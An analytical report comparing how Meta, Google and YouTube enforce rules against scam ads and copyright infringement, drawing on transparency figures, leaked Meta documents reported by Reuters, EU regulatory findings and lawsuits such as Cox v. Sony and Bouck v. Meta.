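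YouTube counts a request as abusive when its reviewers conclude that the sender probably made a false claim of ownership on purpose. Some senders pretend to be a celebrity or a large company, and others want to remove a competitor's video or a criticism of their products. Impersonation is therefore a problem in copyright enforcement too, and YouTube deals with it largely by vetting people before giving them the stronger tools.

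The figures may make restricting access to Content ID look safer than it is. Even a low rate of bad reference files can produce many bad claims, because one file can affect thousands of videos, while a web form request affects one or a handful. In one case, a news channel supplied public domain footage of a Mars rover, and the resulting claims affected everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA, which had made it. Large companies also know copyright law better than most people who fill in a web form, so they would make fewer mistakes even if YouTube gave everyone access to Content ID.

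### What Meta and Google publish about scams

Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The company also took down 10.9 million Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to scam centres, which are large-scale, organised fraud operations, many of them in Southeast Asia.

The 92% is a share of the ads that Meta removed. It excludes ads that Meta never noticed, so it would stay the same if the number of undetected scams doubled. The ads counted in the 92% may also have reached people, because an ad can run for days before a user reports it.

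Meta's account figures depend heavily on what it includes. In *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), Meta reported disrupting nearly 12 million scam centre accounts in the first half of 2025, more than the 10.9 million it later gave for the whole year. Only the earlier figure includes WhatsApp accounts.

A Meta spokesman told Horwitz and Tham in 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and a company statement that December put the fall at more than 50% over 15 months. User reports are better evidence than a removal count because they reflect what users saw after Meta's systems had removed the ads they caught. But the number of reports depends both on how many scam ads people see and on how often they recognise and report one. If scammers switch to more convincing videos of celebrities and viewers report them half as often, reports will halve even though people see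 just as many scams.

Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads for all reasons in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. It removed 602 million of them under the policies "most closely associated with scams" and suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity. Google credits its Gemini models with much of the improvement. It also relies on advertiser verification, an identity check for people who buy ads.

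Google says it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion bad ads before anyone saw them. This is a stronger claim than Meta's 92%, since it concerns whether an ad ran at all. But like Meta's figure, it leaves out bad ads that the company never found. Even on Google's figures, up to 83 million ads could have run before Google removed them.

The same report lists about 229 million ads that Google blocked or removed for copyright reasons. Google's advertising business acted against scams more than twice as often, but these counts are weak evidence of which problem it handles better, since scammers have more reason than pirates to buy ads.

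Counts are also an unreliable measure of whether a company is improving. Google suspended fewer advertisers in 2025 than the year before, but blocked more ads. It reports that wrongful suspensions fell by 80%, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the change as a move towards targeting malicious advertisers more precisely. If that is right, the drop in suspensions reflects better enforcement, but a company that had become more lenient would also report fewer suspensions.

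Error rates have a similar problem. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in twelve was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. They combine enforcement under all of Meta's rules, so they don't show how often Meta wrongly removes an honest advertiser's ad as a scam.

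### The European database

The European Union has tried to make such records comparable. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database when they remove or restrict something. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that the database has had separate categories for scams and intellectual property since it opened in September 2023, so in principle anyone could look up how a platform treats each.

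Platforms have reported much of their enforcement under vaguer categories. An early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), found that the most common category at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn was "scope of platform service", which could cover almost anything. Only Snapchat had scams among its most common categories. One of the seventeen current categories is for any unspecified breach of the platform's terms. A platform that uses it doesn't have to name the rule that the user broke, according to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026). A company may therefore report few scams only because it filed them under other categories.

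The data have more basic faults too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared all 630 million statements that eight large social networks submitted for the second half of 2025 with the first company reports to use a new standard template. All eight networks had problems with consistency and completeness, and some gave different information in their statements and their reports. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.

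The new template lets readers easily compare how many decisions each platform makes about scams, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Platforms must also report the error rate of their automated systems. But a scam that a platform overlooks produces no decision, so it would be missing from the database even with better categories.

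### The harm that companies miss

Meta's 159 million removals aren't enough to calculate its recall, the share of scam ads it caught, because they leave out the ones it missed. The same removal count would mean a recall of about 80% if another 40 million scam ads ran on its sites in 2025, or about 10% if another 1.4 billion did.

Outsiders have found many of the missed items. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research group, reported thousands of Facebook pages to Meta in 2025, and Meta took down 26,255 pages linked to fraud, illegal gambling and the impersonation of public authorities. The group estimates that those pages had run about 5.9 million ads (SecurityBrief UK, *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports*, 2026). In a preliminary finding on December 3, 2026, the European Commission said it believes that fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram drew billions of views in the EU and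 that Meta didn't properly assess the risk (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). Meta can still contest the finding.

Copyright owners have similar complaints. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes an investigation that found pirated uploads with over 250 million combined views. More than 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time it reached cinemas. A YouTube spokesman answered that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year. That is the number of claims, which doesn't measure how many films the software missed.

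These investigations show that both systems miss a lot, but they can't be used to estimate a rate because the investigators looked for violations instead of sampling at random. The Content ID audit comes closest to measuring the share of violations caught, but it covers only music. A similar audit for fraud would be harder to do safely. The Content ID researchers kept their videos private, but a fake scam ad that passed a platform's checks could reach real people.

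Even with good estimates of recall, the two records would measure different things. A copyright claim usually leaves the video up and redirects some revenue, while a scam removal takes the ad down. One account can run hundreds of ads, and one ad can reach a single person or a million. Catching 90% of scam ads would do little good if the remaining 10% were the ones most people saw.

Companies can measure what they miss by checking a random sample of what users see and estimating how much of it breaks the rules. Meta does this for several harms and calls the result prevalence. In the second quarter of 2026, it put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08%. Prevalence differs from recall because it doesn't count what the company blocked, but it does show how much harm still reaches people. The main findings of Meta's report for the first half of 2026 include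 no such figure for scams, although in March the company had promised fuller data on fraud.

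## What Meta's internal documents show about scam advertising

Meta estimates for its own managers how many scam ads reach its users. Outsiders learned of these estimates in November and December 2025, when Reuters published four articles based on leaked company documents. The articles helped win their two reporters a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints all four.

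The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, the Gulf Times copy of the first article. They include presentations, strategy memos and exchanges between staff. The articles give only figures and short quotations from them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams." In his published replies, he disputes what the documents mean but does not dispute that they are genuine.

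### Meta's estimates of its scam revenue

Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products. A narrower estimate covered only "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. By that estimate, Meta showed people 15 billion of these ads a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them, a little over 4% of its revenue.

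The 15 billion figure counts every time an ad is shown, and one ad can be shown millions of times, so it isn't comparable with the 159 million scam ads that Meta removed in 2025. If the revenue estimate covers the same ads as the 15 billion figure, Meta earned about $1.30 per thousand showings. Some people see far more of these ads than others. Meta's software picks ads to suit each user's interests, so people who click on one scam ad tend to be shown more.

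Stone told Horwitz that the 10.1% was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true number to be lower, but declined to give it. Meta said only that fraud brought in less than 10% of revenue, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. The objection is plausible, since Meta made the estimate to plan its safety spending, and a cautious planner would include doubtful ads. But a true share of either 9% or 2% would fit Meta's description. Horwitz reports no similar correction to the $7 billion.

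Meta also carries scams that bring it no advertising income, such as fake listings on Facebook Marketplace and hoax dating profiles. Its staff estimated that there were 22 billion such attempts a day. Meta doesn't seem to have been much stricter with these free scams than with paid ones, as it should have been if advertising income were the only reason for weak enforcement, since staff estimated in 2023 that it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports of scam messages. But handling complaints costs money, and victims of free scams have no more legal power over Meta than victims of paid ones.

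### From a fraud score to a ban

Before each ad auction, Meta's software calculates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud. The software's accuracy depends partly on how much Meta spends on it. In 2022 the company classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, and an internal document from that year noted a "lack of investment" in automated detection. During the layoffs that followed, managers told safety staff to limit their use of Meta's computers, which the company wanted for virtual reality and AI. Stone said that Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

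Meta's written rules also limited what the company would act on. In the autumn of 2024, Singapore's police sent it 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff decided that only 23% broke the company's rules and that the rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter." Those Meta left alone included promotions for fake concert tickets and job ads falsely claiming to be from large technology companies. Better software alone wouldn't have removed these, because the rules didn't cover them.

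Meta bans an advertiser if its fraud score reaches 95%. The threshold matters because, as Horwitz reports, much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's warning systems had already flagged. This is evidence against the technical explanation, though a flagged advertiser isn't always a fraudster. If the scores are accurate, 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90% include about 100 honest ones, and 1,000 with a score of 60% include about 400. Horwitz doesn't report how many advertisers had each score, so outsiders can't work out how many honest businesses a lower threshold would have hurt. But Meta could have held a suspicious advertiser's ads until the advertiser proved its identity, which would only have delayed honest businesses.

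Instead, from 2024 Meta made suspected scammers below the 95% threshold pay more to win the auctions in which advertisers compete for each chance to show an ad. Staff called these "penalty bids" a centrepiece of their work against scams.

To see how this affects Meta's income, suppose Meta has two advertising spaces, and a suspected scammer buys each for $10. Meta then raises the price for suspected scammers to $15. Any scammer who makes less than that from the space drops out, and an honest advertiser takes it for $9.

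| | Before the penalty | One scammer drops out | Both drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads shown | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta's income | $20 | $24 | $18 |

The penalty can therefore raise or lower Meta's income, depending on how many scammers can afford it. Scammers who make the most money from each ad are the most likely to keep advertising.

Stone said that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, penalty bids protected some users at a small cost to Meta. Uren (2025), in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, calls them "a two-sided incentive" because Meta keeps the penalty. Uren's objection still holds because, even if total revenue falls, each scammer who stays pays more, which gives Meta more reason to keep that scammer. Hua and Spier's model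 of platform liability has the same implication. The results Stone described also don't show how much more a ban would have achieved.

Advertisers could often keep running ads after Meta caught them breaking the rules. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some big spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts," could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

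It is reasonable to allow large advertisers more strikes, because a retailer with 100,000 ads would collect 500 if the software wrongly flagged one ad in 200. But Meta could do this by counting strikes as a share of the ads an advertiser runs. A higher limit for big spenders also protects big fraudsters. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

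Some scammers stayed active on Meta's platforms even after staff had identified them. In 2025 a Meta employee began a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer," the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams that week. Horwitz checked five accounts from one report and found two still live more than six months later. Meta took them down after he asked about them.

### A limit on lost revenue

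In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that could cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit covered revenue lost from blocking honest ads by mistake as well as from blocking scams, so every false positive used up part of it. That gave the team a reason to act only when it was nearly certain of fraud.

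Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager's message suggests that staff treated it as a constraint.

Uren compares the $135 million with the $16 billion that Meta expected from ads for scams and banned goods, and concludes that the limit would leave the problem almost unchanged. But the $135 million was for six months and the $16 billion was for a year. Over six months, the limit was about 1.7% of the income from all prohibited ads, or about 4% of the income from higher-risk scam ads.

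Even that comparison may make the limit look stricter than it was. When Meta removes a scam ad, it can sell the space to the next bidder. If the next bidder pays 90% as much, Meta loses only $10 by removing $100 of scam ads, and a $135 million limit would allow it to remove $1.35 billion of them. It is unclear from Horwitz's account whether Meta's staff subtracted this replacement income from the losses they counted.

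Meta's targets suggest that it expected to remove more than $135 million of prohibited ads. After meeting with the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. They planned to reduce it to 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027, which would still be more than half the original share. The first cut equals 2.8% of revenue, nearly nineteen times the 0.15% limit. The target and the limit could both be realistic if legitimate ads replaced most of the scams, or if Stone is right that the limit was flexible.

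Meta acknowledges to investors in its public filings that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue" and that the future effect "may be material." The dispute is over whether Meta held back enforcement for that reason.

### Fines compared with revenue

Meta's staff expected regulators to fine the company up to $1 billion over scam ads. In a separate document from November 2024, they wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk," such as those that impersonate a brand or public figure. This is probably the same income as the $7 billion a year. They concluded that this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads."

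In the threshold calculation from economic theory, a company keeps an advertiser it knows is a fraudster if the advertiser pays more than it costs to keep. The $1 billion in expected fines was about a seventh of one year's income from these ads. If fines were the only cost of keeping these advertisers, Meta would lose money by enforcing its rules.

But the documents compared total fines with total income, which isn't quite the right comparison for deciding how strictly to enforce. Stricter enforcement might avoid only some of the fines, and Meta would lose only the income that honest advertisers didn't replace. Scams also drive away business. Stone said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive who worked on the integrity of its advertising business, said in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*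 (Lazarus, 2025) that if people stop trusting ads, advertising becomes less effective for every advertiser.

Meta's plans also followed legal pressure. In October 2024, executives proposed to Zuckerberg that the company concentrate on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. The following month, staff wrote that Meta's leadership had decided to vet advertisers more strictly only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. If staff described the decision correctly, it directly supports the liability explanation, because Meta would be deciding how much to protect people in each country partly by whether it might have to pay there.

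Larger penalties could exceed Meta's revenue from higher-risk scam ads. One internal analysis estimated that European and British proposals to make Meta liable for its users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. If that is a yearly figure, it is more than those ads brought in. Under existing law, a final European Union decision against Meta over scam ads could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Based on the company's 2024 revenue, the maximum fine would be almost $10 billion, about ten times the penalties its staff had expected.

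### The special team for China

China's government bans its citizens from Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese businesses advertise there to people abroad. These businesses spent more than $18 billion on Meta's ads in 2024, over a tenth of the company's revenue. Meta's staff calculated that 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. They believed that about a quarter of all such ads on Meta's platforms came from China.

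In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with banned ads from China. During the second half of the year, these ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

The company, the law and the market stayed the same throughout, so this is one of the best available tests of the technical explanation. Meta halved the share of banned ads in six months, so it could have achieved a share below 19% earlier. At 2024 sales, the drop amounted to about $1.8 billion a year in banned advertising. The test doesn't show how low the share could have gone, because Meta stopped. Horwitz and Tham also found that the company had shelved other measures that worked in internal tests.

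The later rise is harder to interpret. Scammers may have learned to evade the team's methods, in which case some of the rise would have happened anyway. Meta had also lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese advertising agencies to "unlock" revenue. But the newly approved agencies were bringing in only $240 million a year, about half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. The rise from 9% to 16% was worth about $1.3 billion a year, so unless these agencies grew very quickly, they account for only a small part of it. Stone said Meta restored the freeze in late 2024 because of the agencies' misconduct.

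Meta and the documents give different accounts of why the team's work ended. According to a late 2024 document, Meta asked the team to pause because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck." Horwitz and Tham couldn't find out what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its end. He said Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Lazarus reports that Stone also said the teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams.

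If the team was temporary, that might explain why the work stopped, but not why Meta accepted the result. In February 2025, managers gave up the aim of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from the rest of the world and chose only to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. Stone said this was part of an effort to focus on the most serious harms worldwide. That could be a sensible use of limited staff if the same people prevented more harm elsewhere.

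An exchange from May 2025 is harder to reconcile with Stone's explanation. Staff had found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking ads during the previous month. One asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled most of them. A colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The team proposed closing only the accounts that ran almost nothing but banned ads, which made up $2.8 million of the $28 million. It first wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth didn't object even to that. Meta said the figures weren't final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

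### How the agencies' ads stayed up

Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies, which earn a commission of about 10% and rent accounts to smaller agencies. It also gives these agencies protection that it calls "mistake prevention." When Meta's software flags an ordinary advertiser's ad, Meta often takes it down at once, but it keeps showing a flagged ad from a protected agency until a person has reviewed it, which can take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay was long enough for scammers to "accomplish their objectives."

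Here the software had detected the ad, but Meta left it running. The company had a good reason to want a second check, since a wrong removal could cost an important customer a day's sales. But it could have hidden the ad during the review, instead of making users bear the risk while its slow review went on.

The protection seems hard to justify for agencies with a poor record. Leathern told Lazarus that Meta could measure how many violations came through each agency and "fire your worst-performing customers." Instead, in early 2025 the company began paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads. Horwitz and Tham report that many agencies don't seem to have changed their tactics.

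Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers in the world, violated its rules against deceptive practices. It kept the company as a customer and charged it more for ads. Meta later cut ties with Beijing Tengze but wouldn't say when. Reuters looked for the company's headquarters and found that the address didn't exist.

### The reporter's own test ads

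Horwitz tested the agency system in November 2025 with his own ads. The ads showed money raining down on a man at a computer and advertised a chance to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He contacted three resellers, told them he didn't intend to follow Meta's rules, and sent them the ads' wording. All three agreed to help for a fee of $30 or less and a slightly higher commission.

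Meta's systems began approving the ads within 20 minutes. Over a week, the ads reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Dozens of them wrote to ask about the offer, including a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told everyone who replied that he was a reporter and that such returns were too good to be true.

Meta's advertising tool, Advantage+, also offered to improve the ads. It generated ten new versions, some with AI-generated people. One read, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a "steady weekly income with our proven system." Meta's system suggested approving all ten so it could test them and spend the money on whichever worked best. Horwitz declined, partly because Reuters doesn't let its reporters make false claims. His original ad contained only a question, so in this case Meta's software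 made the scam more explicit.

Horwitz bought only about $300 worth of ads, too few to estimate how often Meta stops scams. He had confirmed in an earlier test that Meta could quickly shut down flagged ads from outside the protected agencies, which suggests that the type of account mattered. But he doesn't report whether the software flagged the later ads and left them up, or missed them. After he presented his findings, Meta deleted its public directory of partner agencies and said it was reviewing the program. Stone said Meta's rules already barred its Chinese partners from working with resellers abroad.

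### Was it easier to run scams on Meta than on Google?

In April 2025 Meta's staff studied online communities where fraudsters discuss their work, and concluded that it was "easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google." Both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising, operate under Section 230 in the United States, and face many of the same criminals. If the conclusion is right, neither technical difficulty nor weak US liability can be the whole explanation for weak enforcement against scams.

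The staff gave no reasons for their conclusion, and fraudsters' opinions are an indirect measure of enforcement. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study the Chinese market, reached a similar conclusion using different methods, including having a consultant pose as a customer. It found that would-be abusers regarded Meta's enforcement as "inconsistent," that TikTok was stricter, and that Google required thorough identity checks.

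Platformer compares the 415 million scam ads Google removed in 2024 with the 134 million Meta had removed in 2025 by early November. Removal counts don't show which company did better, and Platformer notes that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams.

Estimates also link Meta's platforms to a large share of scams, though this partly reflects the company's size. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States. A British regulator found that Meta's platforms were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. Uren points out that "involved" might mean only that a scammer used WhatsApp to talk to a victim found elsewhere. Meta can't read those encrypted messages, so such cases are little evidence of how it screens ads.

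### What selected documents can prove

Leaked documents are good evidence that a rule existed or that a particular person gave revenue as a reason in a message. Other documents might show that Meta later changed the rule, but they couldn't show that nobody wrote the message. Leaks are much weaker evidence of what was typical. If a leak contains all five decisions in which revenue came up, a reader can't tell whether those were five of ten decisions that year or five of a thousand.

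In internal documents, safety staff who want a bigger budget have reason to make the scam problem look large, and finance staff may overstate what enforcement would cost. The case against Meta is stronger because documents from several divisions describe the same conflict between enforcement and revenue. The leak also includes some evidence in Meta's favour, such as a plan to halve scam ads in certain markets and messages from managers congratulating staff on reducing scams.

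Several governments have since sued Meta, but their lawsuits aren't independent confirmation. Santa Clara County's suit relies on the leaked documents and Horwitz's test ads, according to Reuters' *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026). The county also alleges that Meta can adjust the flow of scam ads to hit revenue targets, but it does so "on information and belief," meaning it believes this but hasn't yet proved it. Rhode Island's suit also draws on the Reuters reporting, but adds examples from Meta's public ad library. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one ad promising to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days appeared there in more than 2,000 versions.

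The European Commission based its preliminary finding of December 2026 on broader evidence: Meta's answers to its questions, complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, and public evidence that may include the Reuters articles. It found that Meta had not taken adequate measures against fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. This supports the documents' account of weak enforcement, but the Commission didn't address in its announcement whether revenue was the reason. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

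Some of Meta's practices may also have changed since the documents were written. The Record reports that the company now aims to get 90% of its advertising revenue from advertisers whose identity it has verified by the end of 2026, up from 70%.

Only Meta has the figures that would show how typical the leaked decisions were. In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in Congress, asked Zuckerberg for some of them: Meta's spending on scam prevention, the number of people who work on it, and the company's response rate to fraud complaints for each year since 2020.

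## What copyright owners and scam victims have won in court

Meta's staff compared the company's income from scams with the fines they expected from regulators. Victims can also sue, and a large enough award would change the result. Copyright owners have used lawsuits this way for decades, though the Supreme Court took away part of their advantage in March 2026. Scam victims have tried several ways around Section 230, with little success so far.

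### A $49 loss and a $1 billion verdict

Christopher Calise paid about $49 for a car-engine kit advertised on Facebook, and it never arrived, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Class-Action Over Scam Ads*. Filing a federal case costs about $400, so a claim like his makes sense only as a class action, in which a few victims sue on behalf of many. He sued Meta in 2021, and five years later the courts were still deciding whether he had a valid claim.

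Sony Music and other copyright owners sued the internet provider Cox in 2018 over music that its customers had shared illegally. A jury awarded them $1 billion for about 10,000 works, or roughly $100,000 each. They didn't have to prove losses near that amount because copyright law let them choose statutory damages.

| | Large copyright owner | Scam victim |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the wrong | Can search for copies of a known catalogue | Usually learns of it after paying, and sees only one case |
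| Size of claim | Thousands of works in one suit | Often too small to sue over alone |
| Damages | Up to $150,000 per work without proof of loss | Usually the loss the victim can prove |
| Legal costs | The court can make the loser pay | Often come out of the victims' award |
| Platform's main defence | Section 512, if it met the conditions | Section 230, with no conditions to meet |

The record companies also had much better evidence than Calise. They had notified Cox of 150,000 internet addresses linked to infringement, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*. To show a similar pattern, Calise would need other users' complaints, which Meta holds.

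But small losses can't be the whole reason scam victims do badly in court. A judge also dismissed a case brought by investors who say scam ads on Meta's platforms led to losses of more than $300 million.

### Did Viacom's lawsuit produce Content ID?

Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, sued YouTube in March 2007. A month earlier it had sent YouTube a single notice listing about 100,000 videos, and YouTube had removed nearly all of them by the next business day. Viacom also wanted YouTube to find infringing clips itself. YouTube launched Content ID that October.

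Viacom never won a judgment against YouTube. A federal judge ruled in 2010 that Section 512 protected YouTube. An appeals court revived the case in 2012 because a jury could have found that YouTube knew about particular infringing clips. The judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014, reportedly without any payment. Viacom hadn't asked for damages for the period after YouTube introduced its filter in 2008, which suggests that the filter met Viacom's main demand.

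But YouTube had promised such software before Viacom sued. When Warner Music licensed its catalogue to YouTube in September 2006, the companies announced that YouTube would build a system to identify Warner's music and report royalties. That month, the head of Universal Music said YouTube and MySpace owed his company tens of millions of dollars. Universal signed a licence with YouTube a few weeks later.

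The wish for licences therefore seems to have started the work, and Viacom's suit may have sped it up. But Universal could bargain for a licence partly because it could credibly threaten to sue, so the licences are also evidence that liability mattered. Scam victims have nothing that a platform wants to license, and Section 230 weakens any threat they make to sue.

### *Cox v. Sony*

The Supreme Court threw out the verdict against Cox on March 25, 2026. The record companies had argued that Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing and had cut off only 32 subscribers. An earlier ruling had denied Cox the protection of Section 512 because the company lacked a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers.

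The jury had found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement and could have stopped it. The appeals court rejected that ground because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did online. Lower courts had generally held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it, and the appeals court decided that knowingly serving repeat infringers was enough.

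The Supreme Court disagreed. A company is now liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

- **Inducement.** The company actively encouraged infringement. Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, had marketed its software to users of Napster, a service known for pirated music.
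- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial lawful use. Home video recorders passed this test in 1984, because people could use them to record a programme and watch it later.

Cox met neither condition, since it hadn't promoted piracy and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

All nine justices agreed that Cox wasn't liable, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, objected to the new test. She argued that it upsets the bargain behind Section 512, because internet providers that no longer face a realistic risk of damages have little reason to act against infringers. The majority replied that Section 512 only provides a defence and never made anyone liable. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it doesn't address her point about incentives.

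Hosting services like YouTube still face more risk than Cox does. YouTube sells advertising on users' videos and can remove any of them, so a copyright owner could more easily argue that it is vicariously liable. The ruling also did not change the law on direct infringement, which Perkins Coie notes can be a concern for services that host, copy or alter users' material. In Europe, a 2019 directive makes large video platforms liable for users' uploads unless they use best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified.

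### Will copyright filters weaken?

If liability is the only reason companies run copyright filters, they should now start to neglect them. The Content ID figures described earlier can't show whether this is happening, because YouTube's 2.5 billion claims were made in 2025, before the ruling. The law firm Perkins Coie expects most services to keep following Section 512, since compliance is fairly inexpensive and can end a lawsuit early. But this is a forecast, and it concerns notices and repeat infringers more than filters.

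YouTube might keep Content ID even if the liability explanation is right, because it still faces some legal risk, has already paid for the software, and needs the record companies' licences. Congress could also reverse the ruling. A drop in claims would be only weak evidence for the explanation, because the number of claims depends on what people upload.

Internet providers offer a better test of whether liability drives enforcement. Cox loses a monthly fee when it disconnects a pirate and earns nothing in return, so it probably did so mainly for fear of damages. If providers stop disconnecting repeat infringers while YouTube keeps filtering uploads with Content ID, that would suggest that providers acted because of liability and that YouTube has sufficient other reasons to filter.

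### The lawsuit over Meta's AI advertising tools

The day before the *Cox* ruling, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, allowed scam victims to continue suing Meta in *Bouck v. Meta*. The scammers had run ads in which well-known financial figures seemed to endorse free investment groups. One showed Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting returns of 30% to 40% a day.

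People who responded joined WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese company. Their buying pushed the price from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days. The scammers' partners had secretly acquired 240 million shares and were selling them to the victims. When investors found out, the price fell to 15 cents, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026).

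Section 230 protects a company only from claims over information that somebody else provided. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a company loses that protection if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. The investors argued that Meta had done this through three advertising tools, which Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, describes:

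- Flexible Format chooses the images and layout that Meta predicts will work best.
- Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's pictures, videos and text into new combinations for different viewers.
- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and to make or alter images.

Meta replied that these tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied all the unlawful content. Seeborg disagreed, citing Horwitz's test ad, in which Meta's software had written the promise of a "proven system." He reasoned that a service may arrange what its users write, but Meta had allegedly written some of the false statements itself. The same court had accepted a similar argument in 2024 from Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose image scammers had used in cryptocurrency ads.

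The investors also had to show that Meta knew about this particular fraud, because under California law knowing that scams are common isn't enough. Seeborg decided that the ads were so "facially ridiculous" that a jury could infer Meta knew they were fraudulent when they passed its review. Meta objected that software had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this objection "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software.

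Lawyers have criticised both parts of the ruling. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that an AI tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. That argument is stronger when the tool resizes pictures than when it adds a claim about a "proven system." Still, the most important lie in the *Bouck* ads, that Subramanian endorsed the group, presumably came from the scammers.

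Tushnet objects that the reasoning about knowledge penalises Meta for reviewing ads by machine when it could have reviewed none. Congress wrote Section 230 to remove that kind of penalty. The reasoning may also not cover many of the worst cases, because a more believable scam wouldn't look ridiculous to a jury.

Even if other courts adopt the theory, it gives platforms only a narrow reason to enforce their rules. Meta could avoid this kind of liability by not letting unverified advertisers use its AI tools, and still run ads that scammers write themselves.

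### How the investors lost anyway

The investors had gotten past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped make false statements. That argument led Seeborg to dismiss the case on June 11, 2026, because a 1998 federal law bars large class actions under state law over false statements that lead people to buy or sell nationally traded shares. Congress passed the law to stop investors from using state law to avoid the strict requirements of federal securities suits.

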